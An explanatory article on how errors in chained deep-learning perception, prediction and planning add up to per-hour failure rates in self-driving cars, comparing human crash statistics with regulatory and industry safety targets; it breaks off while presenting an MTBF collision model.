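# Reliability of Chained Deep-Learning Perception and Planning in Autonomous Driving

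## What does a self-driving car compute, and what counts as a failure?

In a self-driving car, a computer takes over steering, accelerating and braking from the driver. It uses camera images, radar echoes and usually data from lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points. Most of the interpreting is done by deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Engineers adjust the networks' internal numbers on large sets of recorded examples instead of writing the rules by hand. The networks are usually right, but they work in a chain, each using the output of the one before, so an error near the sensors can cause a wrong braking command. Engineers express the reliability of the whole car as failures per hour of driving, a figure that depends heavily on what they count as a failure.

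Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, about 67 mph) and another car is stopped 150 m ahead. This example comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car must brake at v²/(2d), which here is 30²/(2 × 150) = 3 m/s². This is firm but not emergency braking, since the physical limit on a good road is about 10 m/s².

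### From sensor data to brake command

In each cycle, the computer runs through the whole chain and issues a command, then starts again. Mobileye's software made a new decision every 100 milliseconds, and in that time the car in the example travels 3 m.

Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, lanes and signals, and gives each object a position, size, orientation and velocity. In the example, the entry that matters is a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead in the car's own lane. Localisation runs alongside perception and finds the car's position on a stored map. Detailed maps do some of the work that perception would otherwise have to do, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). At 150 m a camera may pick up little of the lane markings, but the map already contains the course of every lane.

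Prediction forecasts where other road users will move in the next few seconds. Even a stopped car can be hard to predict, because it might be the last in a queue that is about to move. A forecast that it will drive off could cause planning to brake late.

Planning chooses the car's path and speed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into path planning, behaviour planning and motion planning, in that order. In the example, these steps keep the car on its route, decide whether to stop or change lanes, and set the exact curve and speed, such as a steady slowing at 3 m/s². Control converts the result into steering, throttle and brake commands, using feedback to correct differences between the car's actual and planned motion. Shalev-Shwartz et al. regard control as largely solved by control theory and look for the causes of accidents in sensing and planning.

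A design with separate stages like these is called a modular pipeline. Engineers can test, repair and replace each stage on its own. In an end-to-end system, they train the stages jointly for the final driving output. The term "end-to-end" covers quite different designs, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it overloaded. Some designs use a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Others keep recognisable modules for perception, prediction and planning but train them together, as *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes.

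### How perception goes wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish four types of perception error. In a miss, or false negative, a real object is absent from the list. If the stopped car is missing, planning doesn't account for it and the self-driving car continues at 30 m/s. A ghost, or false positive, is an entry for an object that does not exist. The self-driving car then brakes even though the road ahead is clear, which is dangerous at high speed with another vehicle close behind.

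Perception can also make wrong measurements, where the object is on the list but its distance or speed is wrong. If perception puts the stopped car at 200 m instead of 150 m, planning calculates a deceleration of 2.25 m/s² when 3 m/s² is necessary. Underestimating the distance mostly makes the ride less comfortable. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) identifies overestimated distances and misses as the errors that are typically critical for planning.

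In the remaining type, wrong meaning, the software locates an object correctly but misinterprets it, as when it reads a red light as green. The boundaries between the types are not sharp. An emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead has misinterpreted a real object, but the driver behind faces the same sudden braking as if nothing had been there.

The size of a perception error, in metres or per cent, is a poor guide to its consequences. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stopped car 150 m ahead that is in the self-driving car's lane but is reported 5 m to the side, on the edge of the road. The relative error is only 3.3%. At that range, they consider an error of 10%, or 15 m, feasible for reasonably priced sensors and 10 cm unrealistic. Yet the 5 m error leads to the wrong decision, because the self-driving car must start braking now at 3 m/s²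 or more if the stopped car is in its lane and it cannot change lanes, but need not brake hard if the stopped car is at the roadside. The opposite error makes it brake for a vehicle that is not in its way.

The same 5 m error along the road instead of across it barely changes the necessary braking, which is 3.1 m/s² at 145 m and 2.9 m/s² at 155 m. The paper therefore proposes measuring sideways position relative to the lane, in lane widths, and allowing a percentage error only for distance along the lane.

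The duration of an error also matters. If perception misses the stopped car for a single cycle, the gap shrinks to 147 m and the required braking rises from 3.00 to 3.06 m/s², a difference no passenger would notice. If the miss lasts three and a half seconds, 45 m remain, and the car can stop only by braking immediately at the physical limit. An error is safety-relevant if it changes whether the car brakes or evades when it should, and most perception errors do not change this.

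Errors are harder to define in prediction and planning than in perception. Mobileye, in an account of its own safety methodology, points out that two people will agree on whether there was a car ahead but may disagree on whether the self-driving car should have yielded at a junction. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest planner would crawl in case a child ran out, but nobody drives like that. Counting planning failures therefore requires a rule about how much risk is reasonable. Mobileye has an interest in making this point because it sells a system built around such a rule, but it is right that planning, unlike perception, has no ground truth to check against until somebody writes one down.

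### Broken parts and wrong judgements

The stopped car may be missing from the list because a camera cable has come loose or a programmer has made a mistake. It may also be missing even when every part works as designed, because the sun is low and the network has learned too little from such images. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover these two cases. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, including software bugs, that make an electronic system malfunction. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published as a full standard after a preliminary version in 2019, covers cases where that assumption is false.

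ISO defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit in performance, such as a sensor's short range or a network's poor accuracy in glare. The insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency brake reacts to a road sign. The insufficiency is in the brake's perception, and the trigger is the set of circumstances that make it mistake that particular sign. ISO acknowledges that every such insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but the countermeasures differ. A second computer protects against a burnt-out chip, but not against glare if both computers run the same network on the same image.

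Deep-learning errors fall mostly under ISO 21448, which explicitly lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), covers both wrong outputs and hardware errors of AI components. ISO already lists it for revision.

### With and without a driver

The consequences of a missed detection depend on whether a person is also watching the road, so perception software that is adequate for driver assistance can be far from adequate for driving without a human. Driving automation is usually rated from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver monitors the road and must step in when needed. This is driver assistance, however capable the system looks. If it misses a stopped car, an attentive driver brakes. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take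 over. Driving without a human begins at level 4, where the system must also handle its own failures, such as a sensor blocked by ice, and bring the car into a low-risk state when it cannot finish the trip.

A Level 5 car can drive itself everywhere, while a Level 4 car can do so only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed it. Engineers can make the car safer by narrowing this domain. If perception reports stopped cars reliably only up to 100 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s would have to brake at 4.5 m/s² for every stopped car. With speed limited to 20 m/s, 2 m/s² would be enough. A failure rate therefore means little without the domain in which it was measured. The same software would fail at different rates on dry suburban streets at low speed and on a motorway in rain.

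### Failures per hour

A vehicle-level failure is a failure of the whole car, usually a collision of a stated severity. The failure rate is the expected number of such failures per hour of driving. If the rate is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures, or MTBF, in hours. Mobileye explains MTBF as the average time a system can operate without any failure, but a particular car may fail sooner. With a constant rate, the chance of driving t hours without a failure is e^(−t/MTBF), so a car with an MTBF of 10,000 hours has a 37% chance of driving that long without one. A fleet of a thousand such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have an average of one failure a day.

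Accident statistics often come per mile, and the conversion needs an average speed:

failures per hour = failures per mile × miles per hour

A car that has one collision in 300,000 miles drives 10,000 hours per collision at 30 mph, the average speed that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their conversions. Its failure rate is therefore 10⁻⁴ per hour. By their figures, an American driver spent under 300 hours on the road in 2016, so 10,000 hours is more than 33 years of driving. If the same car averaged 60 mph and its rate per mile stayed the same, its rate per hour would double. Comparisons between city robotaxis and human drivers on all roads can therefore go wrong when converting between rates per mile and per hour, because average speeds differ.

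The word "failure" can also mislead, because sources define it differently. Mobileye counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash. Researchers who test detection software often count every object whose reported position is more than 2 m off. Failure rates under these two definitions differ by many orders of magnitude. ISO accepts a maximum number of incidents per hour as a possible criterion for acceptable risk, but its example limit is "one accident per X km", with no value given for X.

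### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Published accuracy figures for perception mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings in which people have marked the true objects. The widely used *nuScenes* (2019) has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes its scoring rules. A reported object counts as correct if its centre lies within a threshold distance of the centre of a real object of the same class, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. These matches are used to calculate precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the software reports. Average precision summarises precision over the range of recall, and the main score, mean average precision (mAP), is its mean over classes and thresholds.

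mAP also depends on how precisely the boxes are placed, so a score of 0.63 does not mean that the software misses 37% of objects. In one of their set-ups, Deniz and Koçyiğit used an image model to outline objects in the camera pictures and then fitted 3D boxes to the lidar points. The image model found and correctly named 84% of the objects in range, but the set-up as a whole scored 0.298, largely because the boxes were imprecise. The score also doesn't cover the running example of a stopped car at 150 m, because the benchmark evaluates vehicles only up to 50 m. That is barely more than the 45 m that the car needs for an emergency stop from 30 m/s.

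The benchmark also gives equal weight to all misses of a class within range. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a car parked 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. They estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error, and 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They also grouped errors in successive images into single events. One ghost persisted for 19 seconds, through 39 labelled images, so it counts as 39 errors when errors are counted per image but as one event when events are counted per hour of driving.

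Their counts show how much the two quantities differ. On the nuScenes validation recordings, which cover 150 scenes or 50 minutes of driving, BEVFusion, an older detector that combines lidar and cameras, produced 919 critical misses of cars. If each miss counted as a failure, the rate would be about 1,100 an hour. Kaul and colleagues call such counts upper bounds because their filter had no information about lanes, and roughly 90% of the critical car misses lay off the vehicle's path. The remaining tenth would still come to about a hundred an hour, far above the crash rate of any car on the road. A car with an MTBF of 10,000 hours goes through 360 million cycles between failures, so 50 minutes of recordings are too short to measure its failure rate.

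All these figures come from open-loop testing, which scores the software's outputs on recorded data. The outputs don't affect the recording. In closed-loop testing, in simulation or on the road, the outputs control the car and change what its sensors detect next. A late detection may still lead to a timely stop, and a wrong swerve may lead to a situation that no recording contains. A collision can happen only in a closed loop. Researchers can use open-loop data to measure the rate of perception errors and to argue which of those errors would have caused a collision.

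## What failure rate per hour would full autonomy need?

Most targets for driverless cars start from how often people crash, which varies with the country, the year and the kind of crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, reports deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At an average of 30 mph, that makes

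1.10 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

or one death in about 3 million hours of driving.

Newer figures hardly change this. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the first half of the year. The Council counts deaths within a year of the crash, while NHTSA counts only those within 30 days. All these rates convert to between 3.0 and 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

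Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ rounded to the nearest power of ten. The rounding makes the rate about three times as high, which sets an easier standard for autonomous vehicles. At 10⁻⁶ per hour and 30 mph, about 110,000 people would die on US roads each year. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths in 2024. The rounded rate is close to the rate in 1975, which was 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles.

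Death rates also depend on more than driving skill. Among people killed in cars and light trucks in 2024 whose seat-belt use was known, 48% were not wearing a belt. A robotaxi company that required seat belts would record fewer deaths per crash than average, even if its software drove no better than the average person.

### Which crashes count

People often quote a target failure rate without saying which crashes it covers. The choice matters because police-reported crashes outnumbered fatal ones by 170 to 1 in 2024. Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles that year, or about 110 billion hours at an assumed average of 30 mph. Dividing NHTSA's crash counts by those hours gives a baseline rate for each severity. The last column uses the number of vehicles involved, which the National Safety Council lists alongside NHTSA's crash counts.

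| US crashes in 2024 | Number | Crashes per hour of driving | Hours of driving per crash | Hours between crashes for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,000 | 36,000 |
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 | 10,000 |

The last two columns differ because the national statistics count a collision between two cars as one crash, but each of the two cars has had a crash. A robotaxi operator counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the last column is the fair comparison.

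Police reports miss many minor crashes. The National Safety Council's estimate for 2024, which includes them, is 13.1 million crashes involving 23.3 million vehicles, or one crash per vehicle about every 4,700 hours of driving. Robotaxis record their minor crashes too, so comparing all their crashes with only police-reported human crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

### From wings to cars: the 10⁻⁹ target

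The strictest well-known target comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. They argue that society will hardly tolerate deaths caused by machines, so the fatality rate should fall by three orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. In a footnote, they say the fatality rate of airbags and aviation standards inspired the number, and describe 10⁻⁹ as the probability that a wing spontaneously detaches in mid-air. This target is about 330 times lower than the current US fatality rate for human driving.

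The aviation analogy is weaker than it looks because the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. According to certification guidance for large aircraft, serious accidents of all kinds had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together, assumed that there were about a hundred ways for such a failure to occur, and gave each of them 10⁻⁹. One example is a detached wing, and the equivalent in a car would be a total loss of braking. The allowance for the whole car would be much larger.

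A limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour also makes sense only if it counts just the deaths that the self-driving car causes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a car hemmed in by others cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and their stated aim is a car that never causes an accident. In mixed traffic, a limit of 10⁻⁹ on all deaths would be out of reach. US vehicles are involved in fatal crashes at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If only one in a hundred of those vehicles was not at fault, the rate for blameless vehicles alone would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit. If the limit counts only deaths the car causes, the human baseline should also leave out drivers who were not to blame.

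### The European Union's 10⁻⁷

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing such systems to market.

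The figure is much less binding than a legal limit. Under the footnote, it "could be considered", and a manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. A shuttle on a fixed urban route therefore has to match human drivers doing similar work on similar streets, rather than the average for all roads.

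The Commission derived 10⁻⁷ from EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it appears to represent roughly the existing level of safety. It is still about a third of the US average at 30 mph. The two figures cover different mixes of vehicles and different speeds, so the gap does not show that European drivers are three times better.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, and left the footnote unchanged. It also describes the small-series scheme that has let driverless vehicles enter the EU market since 2022, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. If 1,500 such vehicles drove five hours a day, they would cover 2.7 million hours in a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, that would mean on average one death in almost four years. The European Commission has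 begun to lift the cap, starting with valet parking.

### Why 10⁻⁸ is a hardware figure

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, sets a limit between these two targets. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. At level D, the most demanding, random hardware failures that could violate a given safety goal, such as the car never braking fully without reason, must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers also write this as 10 FIT, where one FIT (failure in time) is one failure in a billion hours.

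The limit applies to hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip or a failed power supply. ISO 26262 sets no comparable rate for software bugs, but prescribes how engineers should specify, write and test the software. The standard doesn't cover errors by a network that works as designed, so a car can meet it and still, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it, crash into everything around it.

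Suppose a car's hardware meets the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, while its perception and planning cause one injury crash every 10,000 hours. Even if every hardware failure caused an injury crash, eliminating those failures would reduce the car's injury crash rate by at most about 0.01%.

The strictest target, one fatal failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for the whole car, is ten times lower than the rate of hardware failures that ISO 26262 allows for a single safety goal (10⁻⁸ per hour). Anyone who adopts this target must therefore either require more reliable hardware than ISO 26262 does or show that fewer than one in ten of those hardware failures is fatal.

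### "Careful and competent" instead of a number

Several authorities compare automated cars with human drivers but don't specify a failure rate. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. The commission called this condition a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually call it "positive risk balance". The commission did not say how large the improvement must be, so a car that causes 1% less harm on average would meet the condition.

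The rules that the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2026 similarly require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, as the first global framework for automated driving at levels 3 to 5. At adoption, UN News (2026) expected them to enter into force about a month later. Enforcement can still depend on national law. Canada, for example, must write the framework into its own regulations before it can be enforced there.

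The manufacturer has to demonstrate the safety of its own system through an audited safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and road trials, and monitoring of vehicles in use. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the chairs of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Two manufacturers can therefore satisfy the same regulation with quite different failure rates.

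They can also differ over what counts as a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance on this that the UK proposed in May 2026. The manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard, allowing for national differences. It could model a reference driver, with a fixed reaction time for example, and compare the system with that model, or it could describe how a good driver behaves and check the system against that description.

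British law has a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act doesn't set a failure rate. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

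NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much stricter a standard based on a careful driver would be than one based on an average driver. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 11,904 people in 2024, and crashes involving speeding killed 11,288, with some deaths counted in both groups. Excluding only the alcohol-related deaths lowers the rate from 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Excluding both groups, assuming no overlap, lowers it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate ignores the miles that these drivers covered and still includes most of the distracted and tired drivers. Even so, it suggests that a "competent and careful" standard is stricter by a factor of about two, much less than the factor of a thousand that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted.

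### Crashes per day in a large fleet

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, also arrived at a factor of a thousand, but by a different calculation. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, he starts from 3.2 trillion miles driven in the US each year and about 6 million accidents, or one accident every 533,000 miles. He assumes an average speed of 10 mph and rounds the result to a human MTBF of 50,000 hours. He then considers 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day, or 500,000 hours a day in total.

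With the human MTBF, this fleet would have ten crashes a day. If the cars were ten times better, it would have one a day. At a hundred times better, it would have one every ten days (Shashua says every week), and at a thousand times better, one every hundred days, or roughly one a quarter. Shashua calls a crash every day unbearable for the operator, financially and publicly, and concludes that the cars must be at least a thousand times better than human drivers.

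He mistakenly describes the 6 million as accidents with injuries. The number matches all police-reported crashes, of which 72% in 2024 damaged only property. There were about 1.7 million injury crashes. Using the larger number makes his estimate of hours per injury crash too low, while his low speed makes it too high, because at 30 mph the same 533,000 miles take only about 18,000 hours. These errors nearly cancel out, and his 50,000 hours is not far from the 65,000 hours per injury crash in the first table. The figure is usable as a baseline for injury crashes, though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

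If the fleet's crashes had the same mix of severities as human ones, the daily crash at ten times human MTBF would usually damage only property, and a fatal crash would happen about twice a year. That would still be serious for a company, but less serious than an injury every day.

The same fleet, which drives about 183 million hours a year, can also be used to compare the targets for deaths. The last column applies each rate to all 110 billion hours of US driving.

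| Target | Deaths per hour | Deaths per year, fleet of 100,000 | Deaths per year, all US driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average, 2025 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 60 | 36,000 |
| EU indicative criterion | 10⁻⁷ | 18 | 11,000 |
| 10 times better than human | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 | 3,600 |
| 100 times better than human | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 | 360 |
| Aviation analogy | 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 | 110 |

The failure rate an operator needs depends on the size of its fleet, but the risk to someone in or beside one of its cars does not. A company willing to accept one death a year would need a rate of only 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with a thousand cars, which is worse than the human average. It would need 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ with 100,000 cars and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a million. A regulator and an operator can therefore disagree about whether the same software is good enough.

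### The cost of waiting

Shashua concedes that cars ten times better than people would be a huge achievement for society. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, used similar reasoning to argue against strict targets in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated US road deaths over several decades under policies that allowed driverless cars onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in most of the simulated futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands.

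Waiting for safer autonomous cars could lead to many deaths. Suppose cars ten times safer than people could replace all US driving at once. About 3,900 of the 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024 would remain, so each year of delay would mean about 35,300 more deaths. Cars a thousand times safer than people would prevent almost all of the remaining 3,900. If they took one extra year to develop, they would need about nine years to make up for the deaths during the delay, even if the ten-times-safer cars never improved. No fleet could replace all driving at once, but a smaller fleet would reduce the harm and the benefit of waiting by the same proportion.

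The argument is much weaker at a margin of 10%. The human death rate fell from 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 to 1.10 in 2025, a drop of 13%. A car that was 10% safer than the drivers of 2023 and had not improved since would have been slightly more dangerous than the drivers of 2025. An advantage that small would also be very hard to demonstrate before deployment. Kalra and Groves's argument depends on the cars continuing to improve after release, which depends partly on how the operator investigates crashes and updates its software.

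Supporters of strict targets reply that the public will not accept the comparison with human drivers. If a few deaths led governments to ban the technology, early deployment could lead to more deaths in the long run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assert that society is this intolerant, but offer no survey or historical evidence. One case gives their claim some support. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. But the state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash, so it's hard to say how much of the reaction was to the injury itself.

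Liability may sensibly lead a company to set itself a much lower failure rate than the law demands. Millions of human drivers and their insurers share the cost of their crashes, while a robotaxi company may face every claim from its fleet. Under the European Commission's rules, the manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the driving system throughout its life, even after an authority has accepted the remaining risk. A company's liability is a weak reason, however, for a government to require that lower rate of everyone else.

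Mobileye's position also deserves some suspicion, because its targets have tended to favor its own products. Shashua used the factor of a thousand to argue for two separate perception systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, which is the design Mobileye uses. At the time, he explicitly ruled out being only as good as humans. But in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask for an overall MTBF "at least as good as human statistics". They also require that the system eliminate unreasonable risk and that its provider be open about where reasonable risk ends. This second condition is sensible, since a good average could hide a car that behaves recklessly in one rare situation, but the minimum MTBF is now a thousand times lower than the one Shashua had called a must.

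The average death rate can also fall while the roads become more dangerous for one group. In 2024, 8,553 of the people killed on US roads were pedestrians, cyclists or others outside motor vehicles. If driverless cars raised deaths in this group by 50% but halved those of vehicle occupants and motorcyclists, total deaths would fall by 28%, to about 28,200, even though some 4,300 more people outside vehicles would die each year. Requiring a positive risk balance for the population as a whole would permit this, and so would the EU's definition of unreasonable risk if "overall" means the sum over both groups. A regulator would have to set a separate limit for people outside the car to rule it out.

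## How do component errors add up to a vehicle's failure rate?

Failure-rate targets apply to the whole car, but engineers mostly measure its stages one at a time. The simplest way to get from the stages to the car is a series model, in which the chain gives the right command only if every stage is right. Suppose perception, prediction, planning and control are each right in 99.9% of cycles. Multiplying the four accuracies gives

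0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

so the chain is right in about 99.6% of cycles and wrong in about 0.4%. The four error rates of 0.1% have almost exactly added up, because two stages rarely fail in the same cycle.

### When multiplication holds

Multiplying the accuracies assumes that the stages fail independently of each other. In practice they don't, since heavy rain can spoil both the detection of a car and the forecast of where it will go. For a chain, this matters little. However the failures are related, the chain's failure probability stays within these bounds:

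max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) ≤ P(chain fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

Here p₁ to p₄ are the failure probabilities of the four stages, each 0.1%. The chain's failure rate is at its lower bound of 0.1% of cycles if all four stages always fail together, and at its upper bound of 0.4% if no two ever do. Assuming independence gives 0.3994%, just below the upper bound, so the assumption is cautious for a chain. It is optimistic for parallel channels, because channels that fail together provide no backup.

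How engineers obtained the 99.9% matters more. The bounds apply to each stage's error rate in the car, where it works on the previous stage's output. If engineers tested planning on hand-labeled objects, its error rate in the car will be higher, because perception sometimes gives it a wrong list of objects. Multiplying the accuracies is still exact, even without independence, if each accuracy is the share of cycles in which a stage is right given that all earlier stages were right. A test on hand-labeled objects comes close to measuring this conditional accuracy.

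The series model also assumes that an error at any stage makes the final command wrong. This is usually false for perception, since most perception errors don't change whether the car brakes. The 0.4% is therefore the share of cycles with an error somewhere in the chain. It is still an upper bound on the share with a wrong command, but that share may be below the 0.1% lower bound because later stages can absorb errors.

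### 36,000 cycles an hour

At ten cycles a second, a car completes 36,000 cycles an hour. A chain that is wrong in 0.4% of them produces about 144 wrong cycles an hour, or one every 25 seconds. If each of these were a vehicle-level failure, the car would hardly get out of a car park. Working backwards from a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour gives

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 36,000 cycles per hour ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² failures per cycle

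or one wrong cycle in 360 billion. If the four stages shared this allowance equally, each would need an error rate more than a billion times lower than 0.1%.

The calculation is misleading. If engineers sped up the computer from 10 to 20 cycles a second and changed nothing else, the permitted error rate per cycle would halve, even though the car would have more chances to notice something it missed and would probably be safer.

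Treating every wrong cycle as a crash makes the limit far too strict for isolated errors. In the earlier example of a stopped car 150 m ahead, missing the car for one cycle raises the necessary braking by only 2%. But the calculation also ignores how errors are spread over time, and a car with a low error rate per cycle can still be dangerous if its errors come in long runs.

### Runs of misses

Suppose there is always one car ahead that matters, and perception misses it in 0.1% of cycles, which is 36 missed cycles an hour. Suppose also that only a run of at least ten misses, lasting a second, is dangerous. If a miss repeats in the next cycle with probability r, a run lasts at least ten cycles with probability r⁹, because nine repeats must follow the first miss. Runs begin more rarely when they last longer, since the total number of missed cycles is fixed. With m as the share of missed cycles,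 here 0.001,

long runs per hour = 36,000 × m × (1 − r) × r⁹

| Probability r that a miss repeats | Average run, in cycles | Runs per hour | Chance that a run lasts at least 10 cycles | Long runs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent cycles) | 1.0 | 36 | 10⁻²⁷ | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 32 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 1.4 |

All four detectors are right in 99.9% of cycles, so a test that scores images one by one could not distinguish them. But the detector with r = 0.9 produces about 40 million times as many long runs of errors as the one with r = 0.1.

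*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead and a detector followed by a tracker, software that remembers objects from earlier images and keeps them on the list when the detector briefly loses them. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Once a run of misses has begun, the probability that it reaches 14 is 10⁻¹³ if r = 0.1, but 25% if r = 0.9. A tracker therefore handles flickering detections very well but provides only a short delay when the detector has a lasting problem.

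Real detectors can miss an object for many frames in a row, where a frame is one sensor image or scan. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) trained PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on part of a public set of recordings from Lyft. They used the rest to measure how long its misses lasted, and found a mean of between a handful of frames and about 50. If r, the chance that a miss continues into the next frame, were constant, a mean of 5 frames would correspond to r = 0.8 and a mean of 50 to r = 0.98.

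In practice r varies, which makes long runs even more likely. A miss due to sensor noise usually ends at once, while one due to low sun or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle can last as long as its cause. Suppose that 99% of runs have r = 0.1 and 1% have r = 0.99. The average run is then 2.1 cycles, the same as with a constant r of about 0.52. The probability that a run reaches 35 cycles is about 1 in 140 in this mixture, compared with about 3 in 10 billion if r were constant. A run of 35 cycles lasts 3.5 seconds, after which the car in the example can stop only by braking at the physical limit.

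### From missed cars to collisions

A long miss is harmless if there is nothing nearby to hit. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, therefore multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision. The authors work at Intel Labs and Mobileye. In its shortest form, their model is

λ = λ₁ × S₁ + λ₂ × S₂

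Here λ is the number of collisions per hour, and the subscripts stand for two types of perception error. Type I errors overstate the risk, as when perception detects an object that isn't there or places a real car too close. Type II errors understate it, as when perception misses a car or places it too far away. λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates of these errors per hour, and S₁ and S₂ are the probabilities that the vehicle is in a situation where the corresponding type of error is dangerous. For example, detecting an object that isn't there is dangerous when another car is following closely, and missing a car is dangerous when that car is stopped ahead.

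Both the error rates and the dangers change with the road and the speed, so the full model averages over them:

λ = Σₘ p(m) × Σᵢ p(i | m) × [λ₁(m,i) × S₁(m,i) + λ₂(m,i) × S₂(m,i)]

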